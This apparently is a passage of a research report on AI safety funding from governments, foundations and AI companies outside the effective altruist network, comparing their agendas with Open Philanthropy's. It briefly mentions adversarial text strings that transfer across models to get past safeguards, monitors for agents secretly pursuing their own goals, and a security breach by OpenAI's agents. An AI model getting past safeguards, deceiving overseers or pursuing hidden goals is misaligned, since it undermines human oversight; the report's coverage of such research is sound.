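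The project's seven advisers are mostly established academics. They include Yoshua Bengio, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon. Among the advisers, Buck Shlegeris has the clearest connection to the network. He runs Redwood Research, a Berkeley nonprofit that Open Philanthropy has supported generously. In their statements for the project, Goldwasser and the computer scientist Andrea Lincoln stressed provable guarantees, while Shlegeris wrote about clarifying how severe the risks from advanced AI are.

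Bengio also founded LawZero, one of the 60 grant winners. LawZero is designing an AI system that should be better at judging which information to trust and easier for people to inspect. Bengio may have had no part in the award, since the advisers guide the project's direction and the institute assigned others to assess proposals. A tie like this would still have belonged in the list of relationships that Open Philanthropy published in 2015. In a small field, researchers as prominent as Bengio are hard to exclude as either advisers or grant recipients, even when a government runs the competition.

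Other awards went to people far outside the network. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who study how rules and information affect people's behaviour. They plan to apply the same mathematics to AI systems, including what a system should remember. A developer can do something like making an AI system forget a confidential document it has read, which a company can't do with an employee. This may offer a way to influence the system's behaviour that economists have never had with people.

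Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. Many settings of a network can fit the same training data, and developers can't easily predict which one an ordinary optimiser will reach. Silverstein helped develop an alternative whose results should follow a known probability distribution. She and Ganguli will test whether this would let developers steer training towards models that behave as intended. Stanford's engineering and statistics faculty also won funding for other projects, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*.

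The Alignment Project also advertised on LessWrong, where *Call for alignment, control, & interp startup proposals* directed founders of new companies to the competition. Applicants came from 466 institutions, so the forum can't have been the main source of proposals. None of the economists or the Stanford researchers has a known tie to the effective altruist network. The project paid at least some outsiders to work on the question the network cared about most.

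The institute said in February that a second round would open in the summer of 2026. It has since said it is unlikely to run a similar programme this year, although it expects to make other academic grants. In October the British government announced an extra £120 million for the institute, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. It isn't clear whether any of this will go to outside researchers.

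### ARIA and the attempt to prove that AI is safe

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) hires programme directors and lets them build large projects around their own ideas. One of them, David Dalrymple, designed the Safeguarded AI programme, to which ARIA has committed £59 million. He was previously a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, so a former member of the network effectively wrote the programme's agenda.

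Suppose an AI system is to control part of an electricity grid. Engineers would first write a "world model", a mathematical description of how the grid behaves. They would then set a safety limit, for example a chance of blackout no higher than one in a million each year. The AI system would have to supply a controller and a proof that it stays within that limit in the model. A simple program could check the proof, so the operators would have to trust the model, the limit and the checking program, but not the AI system.

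The proof covers only what the engineers put in the model. If they leave out solar storms, for example, the guarantee doesn't hold during one. Bas Steunebrink made a similar complaint about MIRI's proofs in 2015. ARIA's theorists are trying to address this by building models that "soundly over approximate" the real world, as ARIA's *Funded projects* puts it. Such a model allows for everything that could happen and some things that couldn't. If it allows for too much, no useful controller will pass the test.

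Many of the theory grants went to mathematicians and computer scientists at British universities. Sam Staton at Oxford, for instance, works on the mathematics of probability, and Mirco Giacobbe at Birmingham works on certificates showing that a system will keep satisfying its requirements over time. ARIA also funded Vanessa Kosoy, a former research associate of MIRI, to work on a mathematical theory of learning agents. Her project and several of the university projects have closed.

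ARIA now says the programme aims to show that fleets of AI agents can model and verify critical computer systems and physical infrastructure. Its current funding call is for cybersecurity. The theory grants were originally meant to help people verify the AI itself, whereas the new goal is mainly to use AI to check other things. Governments could use this work sooner, but it is further from the problem that FHI was set up to study.

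### How the public and philanthropic agendas compare

The wording of public programmes has moved closer to Open Philanthropy's. In 2015 the NSF wrote that robots and classifiers should know their limits. By 2025 the AI Security Institute was warning about "transformative AI", meaning future models more powerful than any that exist today, and Open Philanthropy used the same phrase in its call that year. People like Leung and Dalrymple may have brought some of this language into government. ChatGPT had also appeared by then, and officials who had used it needed less persuading that very capable systems were possible. The two influences overlapped, and the programmes' published records don't show how much each contributed.

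Public agencies have been more interested in guarantees than Open Philanthropy has been. The NSF wanted rigorous evidence about whole systems and ARIA wanted proofs, while Open Philanthropy, the network's largest funder, has mostly favoured experiments on existing models. ARIA's emphasis on mathematics makes its programme closer to MIRI's work than to most of what Open Philanthropy funds. A former FHI researcher used the programme's public money to pursue an approach that Open Philanthropy had not made its priority.

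The agencies also paid for more work on today's machines and institutions, such as self-driving cars and hospitals. Universities received most of the grants whose recipients are known. None of these programmes paid for campus groups, career advice or summer schools, which Open Philanthropy believes have brought many people into the field. Governments train scientists in other ways, but they have largely left it to the effective altruist network to recruit new AI safety researchers.

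Funding for Safeguarded AI and the Alignment Project totals about £86 million ($115 million), more than half of what Open Philanthropy has given to AI safety since January 2024. ARIA also funds the Alignment Project, so this total may include some money twice. At least a fifth of the Alignment Project's funding came from a company whose models the AI Security Institute tests.

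## Other foundations, technology companies and their founders

Private donors outside the effective altruist network have funded two very different kinds of work on AI. Civil-society foundations have funded research and campaigning on discrimination, jobs, journalism and democratic control, and seldom call it AI safety. Technology companies and their founders have mostly funded technical research on testing and controlling powerful models, including some research on the donors' own products. This technical research is much closer to what Open Philanthropy funds.

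### The foundations that fund accountability

In January 2017 five donors created the $27 million Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and Omidyar Network, the investment firm of eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar, promised $10 million each. The Knight Foundation added $5 million, and the Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta gave $1 million each. They wanted lawyers, social scientists, philosophers and religious leaders to help shape a technology that already determined what news people saw and affected who got loans.

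According to Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard’s Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017), the three largest donors and these two university centres would share a governing board that distributed the money. The centres were also the main recipients, with $5.9 million of the first $7.6 million, according to MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M*. The donors were open about the arrangement, which gave the recipients more formal power over the money than FHI or MIRI is known to have had in FLI's 2015 competition.

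The centres used their share to work on the quality of news and information, criminal justice, and self-driving cars. The other $1.7 million went to seven organisations. AI Now, a New York institute, studied bias, data collection and health care. Data & Society, also in New York, studied the human labour that keeps supposedly automatic systems running and why it is so often hidden. Access Now, in Brussels, helped regulators apply the European Union's new data protection law. Groups in Hong Kong and Rio de Janeiro received money to study how AI was developing in Asia and Latin America.

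The Leverhulme centre at Cambridge (CFI) was one of the seven. Its grant was for interpretability, a subject that Open Philanthropy also favours, but here the reason was that the new European law had made it urgent to explain automated decisions. CFI therefore planned to bring lawyers and computer scientists together. Someone refused a loan wants to know which facts about her counted against her, but that explanation might be no use to a researcher who fears that a model is deceiving its makers and needs to know what it is computing.

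Jonathan Zittrain, a co-founder of the Harvard centre, came closest to the network's main worry. He thought the fund's subjects had in common "a shift of reasoning and judgment away from people", which could separate big decisions from human understanding. But that shift can happen without superintelligence. A judge who follows a risk score without knowing how a program calculated it has given up some control to software with no goals of its own.

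### Humanity AI

In 2025, a much larger coalition of ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mellon, Mozilla, Packard and Omidyar Network, launched Humanity AI and promised $500 million over five years. If they keep that promise, they will spend about $100 million a year, roughly comparable to Open Philanthropy's recent spending on AI safety.

The headline figure of $500 million probably overstates the new money. Each foundation makes its own grants in one or more of five areas, and Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages a smaller shared fund, so some of the total may go to projects that the foundations would have supported anyway. The MacArthur Foundation described the partners as supporters of the arts, labour, democracy, education and security, and the coalition's five priorities for AI nearly match that list. The foundations seem to have asked how AI would affect the causes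 they already cared about. Their agenda differs from Open Philanthropy's, but it probably would have differed even if effective altruism had never existed, so the difference is weak evidence about the network's power.

The coalition announced its first shared grants on 12 May 2026 (Mellon Foundation, *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, 2026). It gave $8 million to 12 organisations and set aside $10 million for an open call planned for that summer. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists the recipients and amounts. Data & Society leads the largest project, a $3 million programme called AI Civics, which will begin with meetings in public libraries about how communities can influence the AI systems that affect them. Ten other organisations received $500,000 each. The Pulitzer Center will train journalists to report on AI,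 TechEquity will press technology companies to spread the economic gains, and Student Defense will advise colleges with few resources. DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, also received a grant.

AI Now and Data & Society had also received money from the 2017 fund, and Omidyar Network helped pay for both rounds. The field of AI accountability has its own regular donors and recipients, much as AI safety does.

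The word "safety" does not appear in the donors' announcement of the 2017 fund or in the coalition's announcement of the 2026 grants. It does appear in Humanity AI's founding statement, under the heading "Security", where the examples are driverless cars and automated credit decisions. Much of this work would qualify as AI safety under the literal definition, but almost none of it would under the narrower one. No description of the first grants mentions technical research on controlling advanced systems.

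The foundations share one concern with many people in AI safety, the power of a few companies. John Palfrey, MacArthur's president, said the stakes were too high to leave decisions to "a handful of companies and leaders within them". FLI now says similar things, and its coalition also includes unions. Other large donors have no such objection to the technology. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that the Gates Foundation and Ballmer Group were among funders planning to spend $1 billion over 15 years on AI tools for public defenders, parole officers and social workers.

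### Templeton's grants at Cambridge

The Templeton World Charity Foundation is harder to classify, because it paid for research on extreme risks as well as on culture and religion. In October 2015 it began a three-year grant of $2,744,668 to Huw Price for work at CSER, almost twice what FLI had just given Nick Bostrom's policy centre.

Templeton World Charity Foundation's description of *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, a project it funded, closely matches the network's concerns. According to the description, biotechnology might give a few people catastrophic power, while AI might take it "out of our hands altogether". The project was also meant to enlarge the community of researchers and policymakers concerned about such risks. As with the Leverhulme grant, the money came from outside the network, but the applicants had ties to it.

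Templeton paid for a successor from 2019 to 2022, this time under CSER's co-founder Martin Rees. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *A Science of Global Risk* lists pandemics, biodiversity loss and the malicious use of AI as examples of global risks. Misuse of AI is a different problem from AI escaping human control, so the second project's account of AI was further from what had worried Bostrom. Both projects covered several risks, so counting all of this money as funding for AI safety would be a mistake.

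Two smaller grants were closer to Templeton's usual interests. The first, described in Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity*, gave Jesus College $195,421 from 2017 to bring machine learning researchers together with scholars of the humanities and religion. The second gave Kanta Dihal $229,960 from December 2018 to study how different cultures imagine AI. The foundation's *Global AI Narratives* justifies the study on the grounds that people's perceptions affect how a country develops and regulates AI, yet most of the public discussion came from the United States and Europe. According to the University of Cambridge, the project was based at CFI, where Dihal worked with Stephen Cave, Sarah Dillon and Beth Singler.

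Templeton filed the two small grants under "Big Questions", one of its main areas, and both CSER projects under "Other Charitable Purposes". Price and Rees may therefore have persuaded it to go beyond its normal programme. If so, Templeton is a modest example of a funder changing its plans because it was convinced by the case for studying extreme risks, although the people who made that case had a stake in it.

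### What companies and their founders paid for

Four programmes account for most of the documented safety grants in this group.

| Programme | Began | Money | Who paid | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment Fast Grants | December 2023 | $10 million | OpenAI and Eric Schmidt | OpenAI |
| AI Safety Fund | October 2023 | More than $10 million | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, three foundations and Jaan Tallinn | The Meridian Institute, then the companies' Frontier Model Forum |
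| AI Safety Science | February 2025 | $10 million | Schmidt Sciences | Schmidt Sciences |
| AI Resilience | 2026 | More than $130 million | OpenAI Foundation | OpenAI Foundation |

OpenAI's programme was the closest to the network's agenda. At the time, developers trained models to behave as intended mainly by using people's ratings of their answers. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* explains that this might stop working for superhuman models, because if one wrote a million lines of complicated code, nobody could reliably judge whether the code was safe to run and rate it accordingly.

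The company asked for research on several ways around this. One was "weak-to-strong generalisation", which researchers can study today by training a large model on labels produced by a smaller one. The small model stands in for human supervisors, and researchers test whether the larger one learns the intended task or just copies the small model's mistakes. Another was scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people check the work of other AI systems. Paul Christiano had proposed a version of this years earlier, and Owain Evans at FHI had received FLI funding to test one of its assumptions. OpenAI also wanted interpretability research, which might lead to an AI lie detector.

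Grants ranged from $100,000 to $2 million, and graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000. Applicants didn't need experience in alignment. These awards were much larger than FLI's in 2015.

People with ties to the network were involved as both organisers and prospective applicants. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at OpenAI, wrote in For Our Posterity's *Superalignment Fast Grants* that he was excited to have "made this happen". He had earlier worked for the Future Fund, an effective altruist grantmaker financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as Goldman (2025) reported in a Fortune profile. After Yadav posted the call on the effective altruists' forum, a reader urged the movement's organisations to apply, arguing that they would increasingly need money from outside the community. OpenAI chose the topics and publicised the programme, but according to a comment on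 the same post, Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, provided half or more of the money.

OpenAI stood to benefit from the results, because a better way to check a million lines of code would make its models both safer and easier to sell. But according to Best of AI's summary of a TechCrunch report, OpenAI's team had promised to share its grantees' work publicly along with its own, which would let rival companies and independent researchers use it too.

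Fortune (2024) reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI never gave its own superalignment team the fifth of its computing power it had promised, and that managers routinely refused the team's requests for extra capacity. OpenAI's grants to outside researchers still had value for the recipients, but $10 million, at least partly from another donor, was a cheap way for the company to show that it cared about the problem.

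### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund through their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum. The three foundations that backed it were Schmidt Sciences, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the Packard Foundation, which is also a member of Humanity AI. Jaan Tallinn also contributed, and his contribution is the fund's clearest tie to the effective altruist network.

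The fund was meant to support independent research on the kind of product the companies make. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* (April 2024) limited funding to projects that examined deployed versions of general-purpose models. MIRI's mathematical research would not have qualified. Apparently, research on models that companies had built but not released would not have qualified either, although tests are most useful before release, when the developer can still decide not to release the model.

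The Meridian Institute, an independent nonprofit, initially administered the fund and invited selected researchers to apply in the first round. An advisory committee was to help decide how to share the results. In June 2025, Meridian announced that it was closing. The Forum, an association of four companies, has managed the fund itself since then, so it now distributes money for independent tests of those companies' models.

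The second round was more open. Eleven recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals, shared more than $5 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The Forum says the review was rigorous. It published the list in December 2025, a year after the calls for proposals went out. It is unclear how many of the decisions Meridian had already made.

Most of the winning projects were about misuse. SecureBio planned to test whether AI agents could carry out tasks that might enable large-scale harm. The California Institute of Technology would use AI to detect dangerous proteins designed to imitate natural ones. Morgan State University would compare how well people performed cybersecurity operations with and without AI. Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models, had a project closer to alignment. It would build monitors that detect, without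 looking inside the model, whether an agent is secretly pursuing its own goals.

The companies' interests and the public's mostly coincide on these subjects, since no company wants its model to help make a weapon. The companies would find it harder to tolerate a study of whether they should have to get a licence, or of how they treat the workers who label their data. Humanity AI's recipients are the ones likely to do such research. According to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the Forum now plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects aimed at "urgent bottlenecks", which leaves even less room for research that questions the industry as a whole.

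### Schmidt Sciences and its recipients

Schmidt Sciences, Eric and Wendy Schmidt's nonprofit, chose 27 projects for its first AI safety programme, at an average of about $370,000 each. The projects were meant to produce scientific methods for testing large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT. The nonprofit's *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) describes AI safety as underfunded by philanthropists, companies and governments, which is also how effective altruists usually argue for a cause.

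The recipients held a wide range of views. Yoshua Bengio has warned that AI could cause catastrophes, while Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, co-author of *AI Snake Oil*, is best known for arguing that companies exaggerate what their systems can do. A funder that just followed the network's choices would probably not have picked Narayanan. However, the Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy had funded, supplied computing power to the programme.

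Another recipient, Zico Kolter, sits on OpenAI's board. Carnegie Mellon University's *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety Science Program* describes his project on "adversarial transfer". An attacker who finds a string of text that gets past one model's safeguards can often use it against other models, and Kolter wanted to know why. In 2023 he had published research showing how to get around the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard.

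OpenAI gave the Schmidt programme access to its models, and the programme gave a grant to Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's board. Kolter also advises Britain's Alignment Project, to which both OpenAI and Schmidt Sciences have contributed. None of this shows that he did anything improper, and his earlier attacks were not a favour to OpenAI. But these ties are at least as close as many that Open Philanthropy disclosed in 2015, and they have little to do with effective altruism.

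Schmidt Sciences has since increased the size of its grants considerably. *Schmidt Sciences Offers Up to $5M for Trustworthy AI Research* (Griffin, 2026) describes a second call with awards of up to $1 million for focused studies and from $1 million to more than $5 million for large teams. Grants of that size might persuade an established laboratory to change direction.

### The OpenAI Foundation

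The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI, gained access to large resources when the company restructured in autumn 2025. It has promised $25 billion for curing diseases and for "AI resilience", its term for preparing society for AI's risks. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, the foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, expected it to spend at least $1 billion within a year.

The OpenAI Foundation's first grants had little to do with safety research. The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2025) reported that the foundation gave $40.5 million to more than 200 nonprofits that December. In October 2026 it announced another $50 million for 163 community groups working on local services, the arts and journalism. Humanity AI also supports the arts and journalism, but mainly so that people can question AI companies and influence what they build, whereas the OpenAI Foundation wants local groups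 to explore how AI could help them.

In *Supporting Communities* (2026), the OpenAI Foundation calls the fund "product-agnostic" and says that recipients may use any company's tools, or none. The grants are also unrestricted. These terms address the suspicion that the foundation is buying customers, since a food bank would not have to feel obliged to subscribe to ChatGPT. They do less to protect the independence of a local newspaper that might one day have to investigate OpenAI, because the paper would know who funded it whatever software it used.

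Safety research falls under the resilience programme, led by Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba reported that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants across four areas: biosecurity, cybersecurity, the effects of AI on young people, and the safety of AI models. An equal split would give model safety about $33 million, more than the other three programmes in the table combined, but the foundation might divide the money quite differently. Medical research has received more so far. The foundation announced $100 million for life sciences in April 2026, and *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes over $125 million more for scientific datasets.

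Zaremba writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment, and that they now see it as "only one part of the puzzle". His description of model safety still resembles MIRI's, since he worries about systems that deceive people or pursue goals nobody gave them. He argues that companies can't deal with this alone, and that society needs independent institutions to evaluate models. This is a reasonable reply to the charge that OpenAI wants to evaluate its own models. But Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, will help decide which of these institutions have enough money to examine OpenAI.

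Two people connect the foundation to the effective altruist network. Jacob Trefethen, who runs its medical programme, came from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Christiano, who received money from FLI in 2015, joined the board in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that he would serve on the board's safety committee. He also wrote that the AI industry was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level, and that people should judge OpenAI by results they can verify from outside. The safety committee oversees the company's risks, so it is unclear whether he will have much influence over grants.

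### Paying for research on one's own products

A company can influence research it funds without asking anyone to change a result. Suppose a small laboratory shows that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. The chatbot's maker paid for the study, gave the laboratory early access to the model, and will decide whether to renew the grant. The laboratory may publish all its findings but choose a subject less embarrassing to the company for its next study.

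Some grants make the dependence more direct because they consist of the company's product. In August 2026, Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that had recently released two models for anyone to download, announced awards of up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for customising models. The company's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) invited work on making downloadable models safer to release, on how alignment fails and on measuring risk. The credits cost the company less than cash would and attract researchers to its service. They may also be what researchers without expensive computers need most.

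Companies have also started training programmes. OpenAI launched a safety fellowship in April 2026, and THE Journal's *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (2026) compares it with one at Anthropic that gives independent researchers money, mentors and computing power and usually leads to public research. Until recently, the effective altruist network paid for most programmes that brought newcomers into the field. Fellows at a company will probably learn to study the problems its staff find important, and may hope to be hired there.

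The companies' strongest reply is to let someone else distribute their money. When OpenAI contributed to the Alignment Project, it said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant would not influence how the British government's institute chose projects. It added that outsiders should explore ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organization's roadmap", in case today's methods fail. In August 2026 it funded 14 outside policy projects, described in *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026), and invited the grantees to challenge its own proposals. This protects critics less than the Alignment Project arrangement does, because OpenAI chose the grantees itself.

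Safety groups that avoid company grants can still depend indirectly on AI companies' success. Redwood Research, which investigated a security breach by OpenAI's agents, has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that a further $40 billion a year from Coefficient Giving depends on two companies' stock market listings. Redwood doesn't need OpenAI's approval to keep its grant, but its funder will have far more to give if investors value AI companies highly.

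## Did the outside routes fund different agendas?

Some donors outside the effective altruist network paid for research on autonomous weapons, legal liability, jobs, social justice and stories about AI, most of which Open Philanthropy did not fund. But outside donors who wanted to keep powerful AI under control usually funded the same subjects as Open Philanthropy, even when few people from the network took part. A donor's purpose seems to predict its grants better than its distance from the network does.

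### Open Philanthropy's own early grants

The table lists Open Philanthropy's main known AI grants from 2015 to 2018. It leaves out the awards to FHI, which also covered biosecurity, and five years of start-up money for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which was Open Philanthropy's largest AI recommendation of 2018.

| Recipient | Year | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2017 | $30,000,000 |
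| Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | 2016 | $5,555,550 |
| MIRI | 2016, 2017 | $4,250,000 |
| Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms | 2017 | $2,400,000 |
| FLI | 2015–2018 | $1,636,000 |
| UCLA School of Law, for AI governance | 2017 | $1,536,222 |
| Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan, Berkeley | 2017 | $1,450,016 |
| Percy Liang, Stanford | 2017 | $1,337,600 |
| Seven doctoral students | 2018 | $1,245,000 |
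| Total | | $49,410,388 |

The OpenAI grant makes up 61% of the total. Of the other $19.4 million, 62% went to machine learning researchers and doctoral students at universities, and 22% to MIRI.

Open Philanthropy, the network's main funder, doubted the network's best-known technical agenda but still became one of its main supporters. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017), its first grant to MIRI, for $500,000, came "despite strong reservations" about MIRI's research agenda. It limited the amount partly to avoid signalling a stronger endorsement than it intended. A year later it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, with each year's share equal to about 71% of MIRI's 2016 budget.

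Open Philanthropy's university grants were larger than FLI's. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* described the award to Russell's centre as Open Philanthropy's biggest in the field to date, and it was 16 times what Russell had received from FLI. Liang's grant paid for his own work and three graduate students at $320,000 or more a year, while many FLI projects had run on about $60,000. Open Philanthropy wanted such grants to solve technical problems, train younger researchers and establish AI safety as an academic field. According to its *UC Berkeley*, Levine and Dragan each agreed to spend about a fifth of their time on safety. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* shows that 98% of the AI money for May 2017 went to Montreal, Stanford and UCLA.

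GiveWell's Holden Karnofsky had given a reason for this in May 2016. He wrote that most organisations working on AI risk had ties to effective altruism, and that few of their staff had much experience of mainstream machine learning. He wanted leading researchers in that field to take charge of the problem. Open Philanthropy, the network's largest funder, was therefore trying to make AI safety less dependent on the network. It was also trying to interest academics in the network's questions, and it chose its seven doctoral students from more than 180 applicants partly for their interest in AI's long-term effects.

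### The routes side by side

The next table rates how involved people with ties to the network were at each stage of a grant. "None" means no involvement on record, and a question mark means the answer is unclear. The last column compares the topics with Open Philanthropy's early grants and with the research problems Karnofsky listed in 2016. Those problems included teaching machines human values, stopping them from tampering with their own rewards, making them reliable in unfamiliar conditions, and proving that they meet a specification. All the ratings are rough judgements.

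| Route | Donor | Call | Running it | Recipients | Selection | Main topics | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI 2015 (Musk) | Some | Major | Major | Some | Some | Reliability, alignment, strategy, law, weapons | Most |
| FLI 2018 (Musk) | Some | ? | Some | Some | ? | Alignment and governance of AGI | Most |
| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | None | Major | Major | Some | ? | Mathematical guarantees | Some |
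| Britain's Alignment Project | None | Some | Some | ? | Some | Alignment and control | Most |
| NSF, 2023 | Major | Some | None | None | None | Robots, safe learning, generative AI | Most |
| Leverhulme centre (CFI) | None | None | Some | Major | None | Alignment, democracy, narratives, justice | Some |
| FLI since 2021 (Buterin) | Some | ? | Some | ? | ? | Fellowships, development, campaigns | Some |
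| Superalignment Fast Grants | Some | ? | Some | ? | ? | Overseeing superhuman models | Most |
| ERC and Templeton, 2015 | None | None | None | Major | None | Extreme risks | Most |
| AI Safety Fund | Some | None | None | ? | ? | Misuse, testing | Most |
| Schmidt Sciences, 2025 | None | ? | Some | ? | ? | Testing language models | Most |
| Ethics and Governance Fund, 2017 | None | None | None | Some | None | News, criminal justice, bias, labour | Little |
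| AI Forge | None | None | None | ? | ? | Interpretability, control, security | Most |
| Humanity AI | None | None | None | None | None | Accountability, jobs, journalism | Little |

If the network controlled the agenda, routes where it was less involved should overlap less with Open Philanthropy. They do, but only slightly. People with ties to the network are known to have taken part in three or more stages of four routes, and three of those four (75%) mostly overlap with Open Philanthropy, compared with six of the other ten (60%). Changing the rating of one route could erase that gap.

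The two routes with little overlap are both near the independent end of the table, which fits the prediction. But AI Forge is there too, and Open Philanthropy has funded or asked for all three of its subjects. AI Forge and Humanity AI have about equally few ties to the network but almost nothing else in common. Since the network's absence can hardly explain both lists of subjects, the funders' different purposes are a better explanation.

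Where donors let applicants choose the subject, the applicants' interests had the most influence on the research agenda. The European Research Council and the Templeton foundation had no known tie to effective altruism, but they paid Bostrom's and Price's groups to study much the same dangers as Open Philanthropy's grantees. The Leverhulme Trust also began by funding work on these dangers, but the centre it funded moved towards other subjects as it hired people with other interests.

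### Subjects with only one kind of backer

Even FLI's 2015 competition, which involved members of the effective altruist network at every stage, only partly overlapped with Open Philanthropy's funding. About 76% of its money went to kinds of work that Open Philanthropy also supported. The other 24% went to machine ethics and to work on law, weapons and the economy.

AI's effect on jobs is the clearest case of a subject that Open Philanthropy decided against. In August 2015, GiveWell said it had not looked closely at unemployment caused by AI, or at whether AI systems should have legal or moral standing. By May 2016, GiveWell's Karnofsky ranked jobs and inequality below accidents and misuse because the harm would probably come gradually, leaving time to respond, because it was less likely to be a global catastrophe, and because other people were already working on the problem.

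His third reason complicates the comparison, because a funder that looks for gaps will avoid whatever other donors already support. Outside money for research on jobs could itself have made Open Philanthropy less interested in the topic. Two funders could therefore fund quite different work while agreeing about what matters.

Funders inside and outside the effective altruist network both supported work on law and military policy. Open Philanthropy's grant to UCLA's law school was nearly twice the total of FLI's six grants on law, weapons and the economy. In 2015 Open Philanthropy's adviser Dario Amodei suggested that AI running a country's military strategy might unsettle nuclear deterrence, and that this could be one of the most serious and least studied risks. Open Philanthropy later paid for advice to governments on competition between great powers, according to *Our AI governance grantmaking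 so far*. Its early list contains no research like Heather Roff's on individual weapons or Peter Asaro's on liability, and none on narratives and social justice.

There is no comparable list of subjects that only the network funded. Outside donors have funded value learning, robustness, interpretability, forecasting and governance. Recruitment through campus groups and career advice was the main activity they left to the network. FLI's 2015 grants to CFAR and its summer school were an early exception, and AI companies have recently started fellowships.

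DARPA and the 2017 Ethics and Governance Fund both paid for work on explaining AI systems for their own reasons, so broad interest in interpretability did not depend on the network. Dan Hendrycks makes a narrower claim, that enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability in particular reflects the views of Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers". The network may well have favoured that method over others, but these records are not detailed enough to show whether it did.

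### How much a difference can prove

Many outside donors wanted different things, so they would probably have funded different agendas whether or not the network explanation was true. A difference in agendas is therefore weaker evidence for that explanation than it seems.

Suppose that different agendas are 80% likely if the network set AI safety's priorities and 60% likely if it didn't. These figures are purely illustrative. The first isn't 100% because network members took part in most of the outside routes and probably made them more alike. Someone who starts out undecided can imagine 200 possible histories, 100 of each kind. Outside agendas differ in 80 of the first hundred and in 60 of the second. Seeing a difference leaves 140 histories, and the network set the priorities in 80 of them, or 57%. In terms of odds:

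new odds = old odds × (0.80 / 0.60) = 1 × 1.33

The odds rise by a third, from 1:1 to 4:3. This is a small change, though a supporter of the network explanation might treat the finding as decisive.

Similar agendas would have been stronger evidence. On the same figures, they would appear in 20 of the first hundred histories and 40 of the second hundred, so the probability that the network set the priorities would fall from 50% to 33%.

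Some routes had agendas similar to Open Philanthropy's and others didn't, so it makes more sense to judge them separately. Humanity AI's agenda would probably have been different almost regardless of how powerful the network was. If the chance of a difference was 95% with a powerful network and 90% without one, seeing the difference raises an undecided reader's probability that the network was powerful only from 50% to 51%. AI Forge is more informative, because DARPA did want to control advanced AI. Suppose its topics had a 50% chance of resembling Open Philanthropy's if the network set priorities, and a 75% chance if the arguments or the technology did. The resemblance then lowers an undecided reader's probability that the network set priorities from 50% to 40%.

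But AI Forge took some of its questions from a workshop with AI companies, and many people from the network work at those companies. If that raises the 50% to 70%, the answer becomes 48% and AI Forge hardly matters. Much of the disagreement about the network explanation is about this number, which depends on how easily the network's ideas could reach a funder that had never dealt with the network.

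Outside funders also share people, so the results from the 14 routes can't be treated as 14 separate experiments. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that Michael Belinsky, who led Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme, moved to the OpenAI Foundation in July. The Schmidt Sciences programme's advisory board includes Liang, who has received money from both FLI and Open Philanthropy, and Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy for years.

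### Did outsiders bring Open Philanthropy into AI risk?

Outsiders also influenced the network's main funder. GiveWell was looking into AI risk before Musk's gift. Its 2015 report cites conversations going back to one with Jaan Tallinn in 2011. In early 2014 its staff interviewed three senior computer scientists, Tom Mitchell, Stuart Russell and Thomas Dietterich, none of whom had a known tie to the network.

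GiveWell then learned that FLI was planning a conference in Puerto Rico, and paused the investigation to wait for it. Howie Lempel and Jacob Steinhardt attended on GiveWell's behalf. In March 2015, Open Philanthropy called the conference "a major update". Its staff thought the open letter made it fairly clear that many people with relevant expertise saw real risks in AI and useful research to do on them. They were less sure by August, when GiveWell said it didn't know what the signatories had meant to endorse.

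Karnofsky at first guessed that experts had strong reasons for being unconcerned about AI that they weren't bothering to explain. In September 2016, he wrote for Open Philanthropy that reports from Puerto Rico had helped change his mind, along with the reception of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and getting to know the AI research community better. He had also come to think more highly of many people and ideas in effective altruism. So the outside experts weakened his main objection at about the time he was finding the network's positive case more convincing.

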